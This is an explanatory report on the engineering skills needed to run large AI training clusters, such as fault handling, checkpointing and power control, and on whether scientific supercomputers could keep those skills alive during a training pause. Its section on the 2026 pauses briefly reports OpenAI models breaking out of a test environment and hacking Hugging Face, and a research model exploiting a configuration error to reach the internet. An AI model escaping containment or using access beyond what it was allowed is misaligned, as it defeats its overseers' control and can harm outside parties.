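# Scientific supercomputers and the engineering skills needed to restart frontier AI training after a pause

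## Large-cluster engineering and the question of a training pause

A supercomputer is a large set of servers, or nodes, that a fast network joins into one machine. National laboratories use supercomputers to simulate weather, fusion plasmas, nuclear weapons and new materials. AI companies train their models on the same general kind of machine. Most of the arithmetic usually runs on accelerators, which are chips, typically graphics processors, that do many operations in parallel. A single job may occupy thousands of nodes for days or months, and keeping it running is a specialized engineering skill.

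A training pause is an agreed halt to AI training runs that use more than a stated amount of computation. Draft agreements measure this amount in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run uses. If a pause lasted for years while supercomputers kept running weather models and weapons simulations, would there still be people able to run very large clusters, and would they be in practice?

The durability of a pause depends partly on breakout time, which is the time a party that leaves or breaks an agreement would need to reach the forbidden capability. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it usually means the time a state would need to make enough fissile material for one bomb. In AI, it depends on chips, data, training methods and people. A government that has many accelerators but nobody who has kept ten thousand of them working together has a longer breakout time than its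 chip count suggests. The same shortage of people would slow a restart that the parties had agreed to. Scientific supercomputing could shorten both delays by giving engineers somewhere to keep working on large clusters.

### Five skills

Large-cluster engineering divides roughly into bring-up, fault handling, interconnects, power and cooling, and scheduling. These areas overlap. A slow job may come from a bad cable, an overheating chip or a poor choice of nodes, so whoever diagnoses it needs some skill in each area.

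Bring-up is the work between delivery of a machine's hardware and its reliable use. Engineers power up the racks, stress-test every chip, remove the parts that fail and bring all the firmware to one version. Then they run jobs on larger and larger groups of nodes until one finishes across the whole machine. The work takes so long because many faults appear only at the larger sizes. A team may do this intensely for months and then not again until its next machine arrives.

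Fault handling is steadier work. Someone has to notice that a node has died or slowed, decide whether hardware or software caused the problem, take the node out of service and restart the job from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state. Silent errors, in which a chip returns a wrong number without raising an alarm, are harder to handle. Dongarra, Herault and Robert explain in *Fault tolerance techniques for high-performance computing* that these errors are detected only after an arbitrary delay. By then, the latest checkpoint may also contain the error.

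The interconnect is the network that joins the nodes. Large jobs depend on it for collective operations, in which many processors combine or exchange data. In AI training, the typical collective operation sums gradients, the corrections to the model that each accelerator computes from its share of the data. Most large AI runs use synchronous training, in which all accelerators finish each step before any begins the next, so one bad link can delay the whole run. Engineers look for links that fail intermittently, adjust routing to prevent congestion, and tune the communication software.

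Power and cooling crews monitor the coolant's temperature, flow and pressure, replace pumps and valves, and keep the machine within the limits of its electricity supply. Synchronous jobs make this harder because thousands of chips start and stop calculating at nearly the same moment, which causes swings in the electrical load.

A scheduler is software that assigns jobs to nodes and sets when they run. Staff set its rules for which jobs go first, how long a job may run, when to empty the machine for maintenance, and how many spare nodes to hold back. Scheduling is probably the skill whose daily practice differs most between science centres and AI companies, because a science centre has many users competing for time, whereas an AI company may give most of a cluster to one run.

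### Why larger machines fail more often

If each of a machine's *N* parts fails independently and at random, once every *m* hours on average, the whole machine averages *N*/*m* failures per hour. Its mean time between failures (the average running time between faults) is therefore *m*/*N* hours, so a large enough machine fails often even when its parts are very reliable. Dongarra and colleagues calculate that if each node ran for a century between failures, an assumption they call optimistic, a machine with 100,000 nodes would have a failure every 9 hours and one with a million nodes would have one every 53 minutes.

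Real failures are not fully independent, since one broken pump can take down a whole rack. Their rate also changes over time. Dongarra and colleagues describe "infant mortality" in the first weeks of a computer's life, then a roughly steady failure rate for some years, then a rise with age. A crew that restarted AI training on new hardware would therefore face the early failures when it had the least experience with the machine.

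On a large job, the loss of one node normally stops all the others. A spare node then replaces the failed one, every node reloads the last checkpoint, and the job repeats the work it had done since (Bautista-Gomez, Benoit et al., 2024, *A survey on checkpointing strategies*). Frequent checkpoints reduce the repeated work, but each one takes time. The standard compromise goes back to Young's *A first order approximation to the optimum checkpoint interval* (1974).

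Write *C* for the time one checkpoint takes, *M* for the machine's mean time between failures and *T* for the interval between checkpoints. Cappello, Casanova and Robert (2009), in *Checkpointing vs. Migration for Post-Petascale Machines*, derive the result in a few lines. Saving costs a share *C*/*T* of the running time. A failure strikes on average halfway through an interval, so it destroys *T*/2 of work, and it does this once every *M*. Repeating the work thus costs a share *T*/(2*M*). The sum of the two shares is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

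*T* = √(2 × *C* × *M*)

and the share of time lost is then √(2 × *C* / *M*).

If each node fails about once in four and a half years, a machine with 10,000 nodes has a failure about every 4 hours. If saving a checkpoint takes 2 minutes, the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 2 × 240), or about 31 minutes, and the job loses about 13% of its time, which is 13 days of a 100-day run. With ten times as many of the same nodes, failures arrive about every 24 minutes, the best interval drops to about 10 minutes, and the loss rises to about 41%.

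At this point the approximation is starting to fail. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) limits its use to cases where checkpoint, downtime and recovery are all short compared with the time between failures. A two-minute checkpoint with 24 minutes between failures is a doubtful case, and the simple formula leaves out the restart. Cappello and colleagues account for it by adding the time to replace a node and reload, divided by *M*. If that takes 5 minutes, an illustrative figure, the loss rises from 13% to 15% on the smaller machine and from 41% to 62% on the larger one. At about twenty times the original number of nodes, the loss reaches 100% and the job never advances. The formula is crude at that scale, but it gives a fair idea of why nobody can scale up a cluster just by adding nodes.

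A good team can shorten the checkpoint. The loss in the simple formula depends only on the ratio of *C* to *M*, so a team that enlarges its machine tenfold can bring the loss back to 13% by cutting the checkpoint from 2 minutes to 12 seconds. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues describe two ways to do this, which are to make quick copies in memory often and slower copies on disk rarely, and to let the calculation continue while the copy is written out. A third way is to save only what the job could not rebuild, which according to Dongarra and colleagues often shrinks the file by orders of magnitude.

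Checkpointing is routine in scientific computing. In their survey, Bautista-Gomez and colleagues cite a set of workloads from American national laboratories in which 11 of 16 applications rely on some form of checkpointing. Those 11 make up 97% of the laboratories' overall workload. Some of them use checkpoints to archive results or to share the machine with other users, so the figure overstates how many are guarding against faults. AI developers use the same skill. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues also cite Facebook's use of checkpoints in training its recommendation models, partly to survive failures.

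### The exascale machines

The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest publicly reported supercomputers twice a year since 1993. Five machines in the November 2026 edition are exascale, meaning they can perform at least 10^18 double-precision operations a second (one exaflop/s) on the list's standard linear-algebra benchmark. The figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* and match the official June table (TOP500, 2026). The top ten did not change between June and November.

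| Place | Machine and site | Speed (exaflop/s) | Power (MW) | Chip type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LineShine, Shenzhen, China | 2.198 | 42.2 | LX2 processors only, no accelerators |
| 2 | El Capitan, Lawrence Livermore, United States | 1.809 | 29.7 | AMD MI300A, processor and accelerator in one |
| 3 | Frontier, Oak Ridge, United States | 1.353 | 24.6 | AMD processors and MI250X accelerators |
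| 4 | Aurora, Argonne, United States | 1.012 | 38.7 | Intel processors and Data Center GPU Max accelerators |
| 5 | JUPITER Booster, Jülich, Germany | 1.000 | 15.8 | NVIDIA GH200, processor and accelerator in one |

Scientific supercomputing centers are a poor guide to AI training. Many simulations need double precision, which stores each number in 64 bits, because small rounding errors would otherwise build up over millions of steps. Training a neural network can use much less precise numbers, mostly of 16 bits or fewer, and an accelerator with circuits for these performs many more operations per second.

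A second benchmark, HPL-MxP, gives some idea of the difference because it lets a machine do most of the work at lower precision. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that El Capitan reaches 16.7 exaflop/s on this test, 9.2 times its ordinary score. Aurora reaches 11.6 (11.5 times its ordinary score) and Frontier 11.4 (8.4 times). LineShine, which has no accelerators, reaches 7.92, only 3.6 times its ordinary score, and drops from first place to fourth. HPL-MxP is still a linear-algebra problem, however, and a high score does not prove that a machine could keep a training run going for two months.

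The list also leaves out most of the world's AI hardware. The two largest commercial AI sites together hold about 2.1 million H100-equivalents, according to the Epoch AI figures in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single NVIDIA H100, which is 989 trillion half-precision operations a second.

Only 27 of the 500 systems on the November list were new, which TOP500 (2026) called the lowest number ever recorded "by a wide margin". ITPro attributes this to AI companies buying up memory and other components. With fewer new scientific supercomputers, engineers have fewer chances to practise bring-up. A training pause might ease the shortage and reverse this decline, unless AI companies kept buying chips to run their existing models.

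### The pauses of 2026

AI companies stopped some of their training in 2026. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The halt was partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that smaller-scale training and evaluations were continuing. Eight days later, Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that the largest planned run was still on hold.

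In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, its engineers used teams of AI agents to attack the research environments, then patched software, repaired misconfigured services and tightened network restrictions.

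Anthropic's delay was still in progress in early December. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. In his essay, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Smaller-scale research also continued at Anthropic, and Amodei warned that the delay could grow if security work fell behind, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

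People changed jobs during Anthropic's delay, as they probably would during a long pause. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers who had worked on making models more capable had already moved to safety, security and monitoring teams, and that more than 100 other employees were in the process of moving. An engineer who returns to a training cluster after six weeks will have forgotten very little, but after six years the chips, the network and much of the software would be different, and some former colleagues would have left the field. Where training has resumed, the stoppages lasted weeks and the companies kept their staff and machines, so these cases are not evidence of how skills decay over years.

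Nobody appears to have directly measured how well skills transfer from scientific supercomputers to AI training. A fair test would give a crew from a national laboratory and a crew from an AI company identical, unfamiliar training clusters and record how long each took to reach a given utilisation (the share of the machine's peak arithmetic speed that the job achieves). A test of skill decay would need engineers who had been away from AI training for years, only some of whom had run science machines in the meantime. The existing evidence is indirect and consists of fault records and operating reports from individual machines, the experience of a Swiss science centre that trained a large language model on its own supercomputer, and the movement of suppliers, software and staff between the two fields.

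## Commercial AI training clusters: the skills a restart would need

Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Meta trained it on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 accelerators and described the work in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Companies have since trained on several times as many accelerators, mostly by the same basic procedure.

### One step of a run

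A model this large does not fit on one accelerator. Its parameters take up 810 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The optimizer, which turns gradients into changes to the parameters, needs about six times as much memory as the parameters, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an account of training at the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Parameters and optimizer together would fill about 71 H100s before any training data was loaded.

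Meta therefore split the job in four ways at once. Tensor parallelism divides individual matrices so that several accelerators share one multiplication. Pipeline parallelism assigns successive layers of the model to different accelerators, context parallelism divides long passages of text, and data parallelism gives each group of accelerators different training examples. On the full cluster, Meta used 128 data-parallel groups of 128 accelerators each.

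Each step starts with a forward pass, in which the training examples go through the layers and each pipeline stage sends its results to the next. Accelerators that share a layer's matrix must combine their partial results before any of them can continue. A backward pass then runs through the layers in reverse and computes the gradients. The groups sum their gradients in a collective operation that spans the cluster, and every accelerator updates its share of the parameters before the next step starts.

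Engineers have to fit these exchanges to the network. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that on Meta's newer clusters, the delay between accelerators in different buildings is 30 times as long as within a rack. Meta usually keeps tensor parallelism inside a single node, because the accelerators can do little else while they wait for its results. Gradient sums can travel further, since the software can send some of them while the backward pass is still computing others.

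The pipeline needs tuning as well. Meta divides each batch of examples into slices, and the later stages sit idle until the first slice reaches them. If *P* sets of accelerators form the pipeline, each set holds *V* separate blocks of layers, and the batch has *M* slices, then the idle time as a share of the working time is

(*P* − 1) / (*V* × *M*)

With 16 sets and 32 slices, that is 47% if each set holds one block and 12% if each holds four. But more blocks mean more messages, so the best choice depends on the network. Meta also removed one layer from the first stage and one from the last, because those stages had extra work. After this tuning, utilisation was between 38% and 43%.

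### Finding and replacing a failed part

When one accelerator stops, the others soon reach a collective operation and wait for it, so thousands of accelerators look equally stuck. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta tool that traces which accelerator is waiting for which until it reaches one that is holding up the rest. If the job is slow but still moving, the cause is usually the accelerator that spends the least time in collective operations, because it arrives last and never has to wait. Meta's engineers tested the tool by deliberately causing about 1,500 faults in jobs that each used only hundreds of accelerators, and it identified the right node in 97.8% of cases.

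ByteDance's engineers accept a less precise diagnosis. When a job hangs, their software compares what every process was executing, assumes the majority are healthy, and removes the whole pipeline group that contains the exceptions. This can mean discarding eight nodes to remove one or two bad ones. On a cluster of 1,200 nodes, Wan and colleagues think this wastes less computing time than leaving every node idle during a longer search.

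Silent errors need a different method, because no process stops. With 24 suspect nodes, ByteDance's software replays a reduced version of the job on six groups of four and records which group goes wrong. It then regroups the nodes so that no two from the same group stay together, and replays the job again. The faulty node is the only one that was in both groups that went wrong. This works if only one node is at fault, which Wan and colleagues say is typical.

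The replacement comes from a pool of spare nodes that have already loaded the software and passed a self-check. ByteDance sizes the pool from past failure rates so that it has enough spares in 99% of cases, and a job on 1,024 nodes needs only four. The job then reloads its last checkpoint. ByteDance saves one after every step in the nodes' own memory and puts a copy on a node in a different parallel group, so that both copies are not lost together. In tests this slowed training by less than 1%. The checkpoint formula gives a very short interval between saves when each one takes so little time.

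### What failed, and how often

Meta logged 466 interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training. Of these, 47 were planned, either by operators or as automated maintenance, and the other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. The cluster still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. In a similar log of a later Meta job on about 32,000 accelerators, Salpekar and colleagues report useful training time of between 95% and 97%.

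| Cause of unexpected interruption | Llama 3, about 16,000 accelerators | Later job, about 32,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty accelerator | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| Accelerator's main memory | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| Software bug | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Node maintenance | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
| Silent data corruption | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%), with other numerical errors |
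| Devices on a node's internal PCIe links | not listed | 122 (18%) |
| Other or unknown | 72 (17%) | 188 (28%) |
| Total | 419 | 678 |

The percentages for Llama 3 come from Meta's counts. Meta printed 30.1% for faulty accelerators, but 148 out of 419 is 35%.

The Llama 3 cluster had about 3.8 unexpected interruptions per 1,000 nodes per day, assuming eight accelerators per node, and the later job had 2.3. Salpekar and colleagues credit the fall in accelerator faults to work on specific kinds of failure and quick removal of malfunctioning parts. But PCIe faults, which were negligible in the previous version of the system, had become the second-largest cause of interruptions. If the causes can change this much between two versions at one company, a crew that returned to new chips after several years would have to learn many of them again.

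ByteDance kept effective training time as high as 97% over a three-month job on 9,600 accelerators. The figure fell late in the run, partly because the hardware was ageing and new code for training on longer texts, deployed for the first time, failed several times. People also stop jobs deliberately to change the code or data. These stops made up 17% of the incidents ByteDance recorded across 778,135 training jobs in three months.

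The time lost depends heavily on the type of fault. In ByteDance's two production runs, the average time from locating a fault to restarting was 93 seconds for errors in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, and 71 minutes when the training calculation had produced an invalid number. Bad data, a code bug or a damaged chip can each produce an invalid number, so somebody who knows both the model and the hardware may have to investigate.

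### At 100,000 accelerators

Restarting gets slower as a cluster grows. Salpekar and colleagues found that the time accelerators took to open connections to one another rose from 17 seconds at 16,000 accelerators to about 200 seconds at 98,000. Meta was already using its own communication library, which Si and colleagues say had made start-up as much as 11 times faster at 96,000 accelerators. The first step after a restart can take several more minutes because the software has to compile code and load data. A full recovery took up to 10 minutes.

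Salpekar and colleagues give 18 minutes as the time between failures at this size. A job that stopped for 10 of those minutes would train for the other 8, or 44% of the time.

The 44% figure is uncertain. It assumes a failure rate per node almost three times that of the 32,000-accelerator job, and Salpekar and colleagues call this higher rate an estimate in one passage and production data in another. At the 32,000-accelerator job's rate, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would fail about every 50 minutes, and the same recovery time would leave 80% of the time for training. But even at the higher failure rate, 44% is too high, because the calculation leaves out the work that a job repeats after reloading its checkpoint.

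They avoid restarting the whole cluster by dividing its 98,304 accelerators into 12 groups of 8,192, each with a full copy of the model. When a group fails, the other 11 continue training while it restarts. The returning group copies the latest parameters from a healthy one and contributes a gradient of zero to the step in progress, after which all 12 copies match again. With this method, a failure stops the whole cluster for about 3 minutes and leaves it running at eleven-twelfths of its capacity for another 7. Effective training time is 80%.

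That figure comes from one short experiment rather than a full training run. Salpekar and colleagues checked the effect on model quality with only 256 accelerators, and planned to repeat the large test when 100,000 accelerators were free again. Even without a pause, engineers at Meta evidently get little practice at this scale.

### Why the power draw swings

An accelerator draws nearly its maximum power while it calculates and may fall close to its idle level while it exchanges gradients or waits for a checkpoint. In synchronous training, thousands of accelerators do this at the same time, so the changes add up instead of cancelling out. Meta saw swings of tens of megawatts during the Llama 3 run, and Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA warn in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025) that swings can reach hundreds of megawatts.

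The frequency of the power swings matters as well as their size. Choukse and colleagues recorded the power draw of a large training job and found that the swings were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Long transmission lines have natural oscillations below about 1 cycle per second, and neighbouring generators can oscillate against each other at 1 to 2.5. A load that swings at the same frequency can amplify these oscillations. Turbine shafts have their own critical frequencies, from about 7 cycles per second upward, and swings at those frequencies could at worst break a shaft. Choukse and colleagues cite as a precedent a faulty power plant in Florida that set off grid oscillations in January 2019 with a disturbance of about 200 megawatts. The incident caused no serious disruption, but they think a large training job could cause a larger disturbance.

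Utilities may therefore limit how fast a site changes its power draw and how much of the swing falls at critical frequencies. One way to comply is to run unneeded computation whenever an accelerator's activity drops. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that does this with matrix multiplications. It slowed training by less than 5%, but it wasted electricity and occupied many processor cores. Other options are energy storage in the racks and firmware that limits how quickly an accelerator's power can change. NVIDIA has built such limits into its GB200 systems.

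Power control can also interfere with fault handling. In Meta's 98,000-accelerator test, a power smoother reacted to the failed group and added 45 seconds to the stoppage. An engineer would have to know both systems to diagnose that delay.

### How large the sites are

El Capitan has roughly 45,000 accelerators, almost three times as many as the Llama 3 run used and a little under half as many as Meta's largest test. The number of parts its crew must keep working is therefore broadly similar to that of a large training run.

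The largest AI sites have far more electrical capacity than scientific supercomputers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts of capacity for computing hardware, followed by Colossus 2 with about 946 and OpenAI's site in Abilene with about 824. New Carlisle's capacity is about 35 times El Capitan's 29.7 megawatts. The comparison is loose because El Capitan's figure is the power it drew during a benchmark, while New Carlisle's is its capacity, and Epoch AI estimates that AI sites typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average. A site may also divide its accelerators among many jobs. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

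According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If companies kept building at that pace through a two-year pause, to run existing models for more customers, the largest site at the end would have about 11 times the capacity of the largest at the start. Even engineers who had kept their skills could then have to work with a cluster larger than anyone had trained on.

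### Which skills ordinary cloud work would preserve

During a pause, cloud companies would presumably keep running existing models for customers (inference). Fleet repair would continue almost unchanged, since bad memory, loose cables and faulty firmware also disable inference nodes. Crews would get less practice at finding the one bad node that has stopped an entire training job, because an inference service can usually send requests to other nodes. Meta's engineers found that training Llama 3 on 16,000 accelerators was more complex and could fail in more ways than running the much larger clusters of ordinary processors the company had already operated.

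Screening for silent data corruption would partly survive a pause, because cloud customers also need correct answers and companies have reason to keep testing their chips. But training's heavy load can expose defects that factory tests miss, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), which also cites a Google estimate of one corruption event every week or two in Gemini training. NVIDIA's standard diagnostic tool caught only 70% of such faults at ByteDance. At Meta, the 37 numerical interruptions in the later log came from seven nodes, but investigations took between several hours and several days. In one case, engineers noticed that 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped to enormous values. They used the parameters' position in the model to trace the faulty node, a skill nobody would practise on an inference cluster.

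Network engineers would still have work, but on a different problem. Meta uses the same communication library for training and inference, but Si and colleagues explain that inference sends small and medium-sized messages that must arrive quickly, while training moves much larger volumes. Power crews would still maintain substations and cooling, but they would probably see few of the large rhythmic power swings, because separate customer requests do not synchronize the whole site.

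Some skills have no close substitute in cloud work. The clearest example is setting up parallelism at full scale, because settings that work in small tests often perform poorly on a large cluster. ByteDance's engineers started their two production runs with a basic version of the code and improved it during training, which raised utilisation by 25% in one run and 58% in the other. They also had to distinguish their own mistakes from hardware faults. In one month of large jobs, users' code caused 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses.

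Loss spikes are sudden jumps in a model's measured error during training. Engineers may respond by skipping a batch of data or changing the size of each update to the parameters. This skill is hard to keep up even without a pause, since Meta saw few spikes while training Llama 3 and never had to intervene to correct one that threatened the run. A well-documented training recipe might replace some of this experience, at least for a model of similar size and design.

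Large reinforcement-learning systems are newer and more complicated. Some accelerators generate attempts at a task while others update the model, and the repair depends on which role failed. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training*, a paper from December 2025, presents RobustRL as the first system to handle machine failures in all of these roles. If that is right, engineers had been doing this for less than a year when the pauses of 2026 began, and few can have had much experience to lose.

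Crews could rehearse some of this without training a model. Meta built an emulator that runs the software of a 100,000-accelerator job on ordinary processors and skips most of the arithmetic. Engineers used it to find that one coordination step would take 9 seconds at full scale, and they cut that to 0.7 seconds before the accelerators were available. The real cluster later matched the result. The emulator cannot reveal faults in code that runs on the accelerators, but it exercises scheduling, storage, data loading and recovery.

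### How much of the work is automated

Conventional software already does most routine repair. In the 54 days of the Llama 3 log, Meta's staff had to make a significant manual intervention only three times. Across 19 ByteDance jobs on at least 9,600 accelerators each, real-time checks and removal of the suspect node resolved 33% of failures, a simple retry resolved 23%, and reverting to older code resolved 9%. These tools mostly apply rules that engineers wrote, such as a temperature limit or a comparison of error records.

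There is much less evidence about AI agents. Wan and colleagues mention a system by Hu and colleagues in which a language model reads a stopped job's logs and, together with fixed rules, diagnoses the fault. Wan's group objects that the system relies on logs alone, which are of little use when a job hangs without writing any. During its September pause, OpenAI used agents to test the security of its research environments. Neither example shows how much of a cluster engineer's work an agent could take over, or whether an agent could bring up an unfamiliar machine.

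A model kept through a pause could help a new crew, especially if the company had also kept its code, fault records and repair instructions. The model's knowledge would be weakest on chips released after its training. Wan and colleagues report that diagnostic tools already lag behind new hardware, and that their own workarounds matter most in the early months of a new cluster. A restarting crew would also need the most help in those months.

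## Frontier: finding and surviving hardware faults

Frontier was a new kind of machine, and engineers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee spent its early months learning how it failed. It has 9,408 nodes, each with one AMD processor and four AMD MI250X accelerators, for a total of 37,632 accelerators. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built it from more than 60 million parts during the shortages of the COVID-19 pandemic. Ezell recalls in *Frontier node health checking and state management* that parts were reaching HPE on the same day workers installed them in nodes. HPE delivered the machine over several weeks in late 2021, before Oak Ridge had enough automated tests to tell which nodes were healthy.

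In May 2022, Frontier became the first machine on the TOP500 list to pass one exaflop/s. Data Center Dynamics, citing InsideHPC, reported that it was still failing every day under demanding workloads. Problems with Slingshot, HPE's interconnect, had lasted from late 2021 into the spring, and some of the remaining faults were in the accelerators.

Justin Whitt, the programme director, said, "Mean time between failure on a system this size is hours, it's not days." A full day without a failure "would be outstanding", he said. His goal was several hours between failures, somewhat longer than the machine was then achieving. Most of the problems came from very large jobs that needed all the hardware to work together.

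### Tracing a failed job to one part

Whitt described the faults as typical of a machine's early life, but Oak Ridge was still running special studies to reduce them in January 2024, about two years after delivery. *Multi-stage Approach for Identifying Defective Hardware in Frontier*, by Hagerty, Warner and Webb, describes two of these studies.

The first began in September 2022 and used LAMMPS, a program that simulates molecules. The engineers chose it because it already tended to cause or expose hardware failures. It fills most of an accelerator's memory and reads it in patterns that strain the hardware. When a large job failed, the engineers ran smaller and smaller jobs on the suspect nodes until they isolated a single part. They ran 244 jobs in about four months and found 19 cases of defective hardware.

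They also tried to make the machine more reliable by changing its settings. Lowering each accelerator's power limit from 560 to 500 watts made no substantial difference. They then raised the voltage of the memory controller, and 17 of 50 one-hour jobs on 4,096 nodes failed. With the memory also running a third slower, 11 of 50 failed, a difference that could easily be chance.

The second study ran from June 2023 to January 2024 and used HACC, a program that simulates the evolution of the universe. Each job took about 75 to 90 minutes, whatever its size. The percentages below are correct only if no job had more than one recorded failure.

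| Phase | Nodes per job | Jobs | Power faults | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000–9,072 | 57 | 20 | 36 (63%) |
| 3 | 2,500–7,500 | 66 | 10 | 21 (32%) |
| 4 | 2,500 | 78 | 5 | 19 (24%) |
| 5 | 7,500 | 19 | 2 | 7 (37%) |
| 6 | 2,500 | 70 | 5 | 16 (23%) |

The engineers traced the power faults to one type of part and replaced it across the machine. Hagerty and colleagues report that power faults fell by 75% between phases 2 and 4, but the later jobs were also smaller. The fall per node was somewhere between a third and 70%. Phases 4 and 6 are easier to compare because they used jobs of the same size, and the overall failure rate hardly changed between them. Network faults rose from none to eight, while unexplained and miscellaneous failures fell from 13 to one.

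These two phases also allow a rough estimate for the whole machine. Together, 35 of 148 jobs failed. If failures are random, the share of jobs that survive for a time *t* is

e^(−*t*/*M*)

where *M* is the mean time between failures for the 2,500 nodes in use. A survival rate of 76% over about 80 minutes gives an *M* of about 5 hours, which corresponds to about 80 minutes for all 9,408 nodes. With a checkpoint that takes two minutes, a job on the entire machine would lose a little over a fifth of its time, even before counting restarts.

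That is about 1.9 failures per 1,000 nodes per day, half the rate in Meta's Llama 3 log. But Frontier's nodes have half as many accelerators, so the rate per accelerator is almost the same. The match may be partly coincidence, since Oak Ridge's count includes file-system errors and the two programs load the hardware differently. Still, Frontier's crew seems to get about as much practice with faults as the crew of an AI cluster with the same number of accelerators.

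The work is also similar. An error message on Frontier that begins "Memory access fault by GPU" can come from damaged memory, a compiler bug or a mistake in the user's program. ByteDance's engineers also had difficulty finding the cause of illegal memory accesses. Patterns are hard to notice because technicians work in shifts, so ten identical faults on one day might go to ten different people.

Hagerty and colleagues found that failures came in "seasons", with one kind dominating for perhaps a month. At any time, a very small group of nodes also had obscure faults. One node, identified in January 2024, failed only one version of one test, in about 10% of runs, and engineers could not tell from its logs which part was faulty. In such cases, they move parts one by one into a healthy node until the fault moves too.

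### Keeping bad nodes away from jobs

Oak Ridge's first defence is a script called checknode. Every node runs the full script at startup, before the scheduler can assign it jobs. The script confirms that all the processors, accelerators and memory are present, that their firmware is the right version, and that the network links run at full speed. It also checks for uncorrected memory errors and times a matrix multiplication. A shorter set of checks runs after every job.

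If a check fails, the script tells the scheduler to stop sending jobs to the node and records the reason. When the node later passes, the script returns it to service, but by default a node that a person removed stays out until a person releases it. For hardware faults, the engineer in charge of the node's row of cabinets finds the cause, removes the node and its partner on the same blade, and asks a technician for a repair. After the repair, the engineer runs a set of test programs before putting the node back.

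Oak Ridge added checks as new faults appeared. In one case, HPE noticed that a collective operation in which every process sends data to every other had become slow. Engineers divided the nodes into smaller and smaller groups and found that leaving certain nodes out restored the speed. Rebooting fixed those nodes, but others then developed the same fault, and nothing in the logs explained why. AMD eventually found a firmware bug that stopped the main processor from running at its highest speed, so it could not feed data to the network quickly enough. AMD wrote a quick test for the problem, which Oak Ridge added to checknode, and a firmware fix followed about two weeks later.

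A quick check can miss a part that fails only under a long, heavy load, so in November 2022 Oak Ridge started testing nodes while they were idle. When a job needs the whole machine, the scheduler holds free nodes until the rest are available, and test jobs can use the waiting nodes without delaying anyone. These tests typically cover about 1,000 nodes and finish in less than an hour. Each node runs programs whose correct behaviour the engineers already know. If a program fails, they usually remove the node and repeat the test.

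This method cannot guarantee that every node gets tested regularly, so in April 2023 Oak Ridge added a mandatory weekly test. After each job, the checknode script looked up the node's last test. If the node had failed that test, or had not been tested for more than a week, the script removed it from service and immediately ran a short set of tests.

In June 2023, the idle-time method used more than ten times the computing resources of the weekly method, but it found five hardware defects. The weekly method recorded three failures in the six months before October 2023, and none in 39,437 further screenings. Oak Ridge ended the weekly tests in December because they kept taking large groups of nodes away from users and found very little.

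Hagerty and colleagues suggest that the weekly tests may have been too short. The weekly version of LAMMPS ran for less than a minute, compared with 24 minutes in the idle-time tests. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The long version found one failure in every 14,618 runs. At that rate, it would have found only about three in 39,437 runs, with about a 7% chance of finding none.

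Between October 2023 and April 2024, Oak Ridge completed 1.9 million tests during idle time. One test failed 2,796 times on a few nodes, probably because of a software bug. The other tests failed 451 times on 99 nodes. The causes included 54 software bugs, 12 uncorrectable memory errors and 11 cases of numerical instability, which may cause silent errors.

Idle-time testing suits a science centre because users' jobs leave many gaps in the schedule. A training run that occupies a whole cluster for months leaves few gaps, so an AI company would probably have to swap nodes out for spares in turn to test them as thoroughly.

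### From one machine to the next

Oak Ridge evaluated outside software, then adapted checknode from the script it already used on Summit, Frontier's predecessor. Summit had NVIDIA accelerators and IBM processors, but Ezell says moving the script to Frontier was "quite straightforward". The method of removing and returning nodes could stay much the same, though the individual checks had to change.

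There is some evidence that this kind of experience reduces failures. *Examining Failures and Repairs on Supercomputers with Multi-GPU Compute Nodes* (Taherin, Patel and colleagues, 2021) compared two machines at the Tokyo Institute of Technology. On Tsubame-2 (2010), about 70% of accelerator failures affected more than one accelerator in the same node. On Tsubame-3 (2017), 7% did, even though each node had four accelerators instead of three. Taherin and colleagues credit health tests and early replacements that the staff had learned to use on the first machine. But users had also become more careful in debugging their programs, and the hardware was different, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from the staff.

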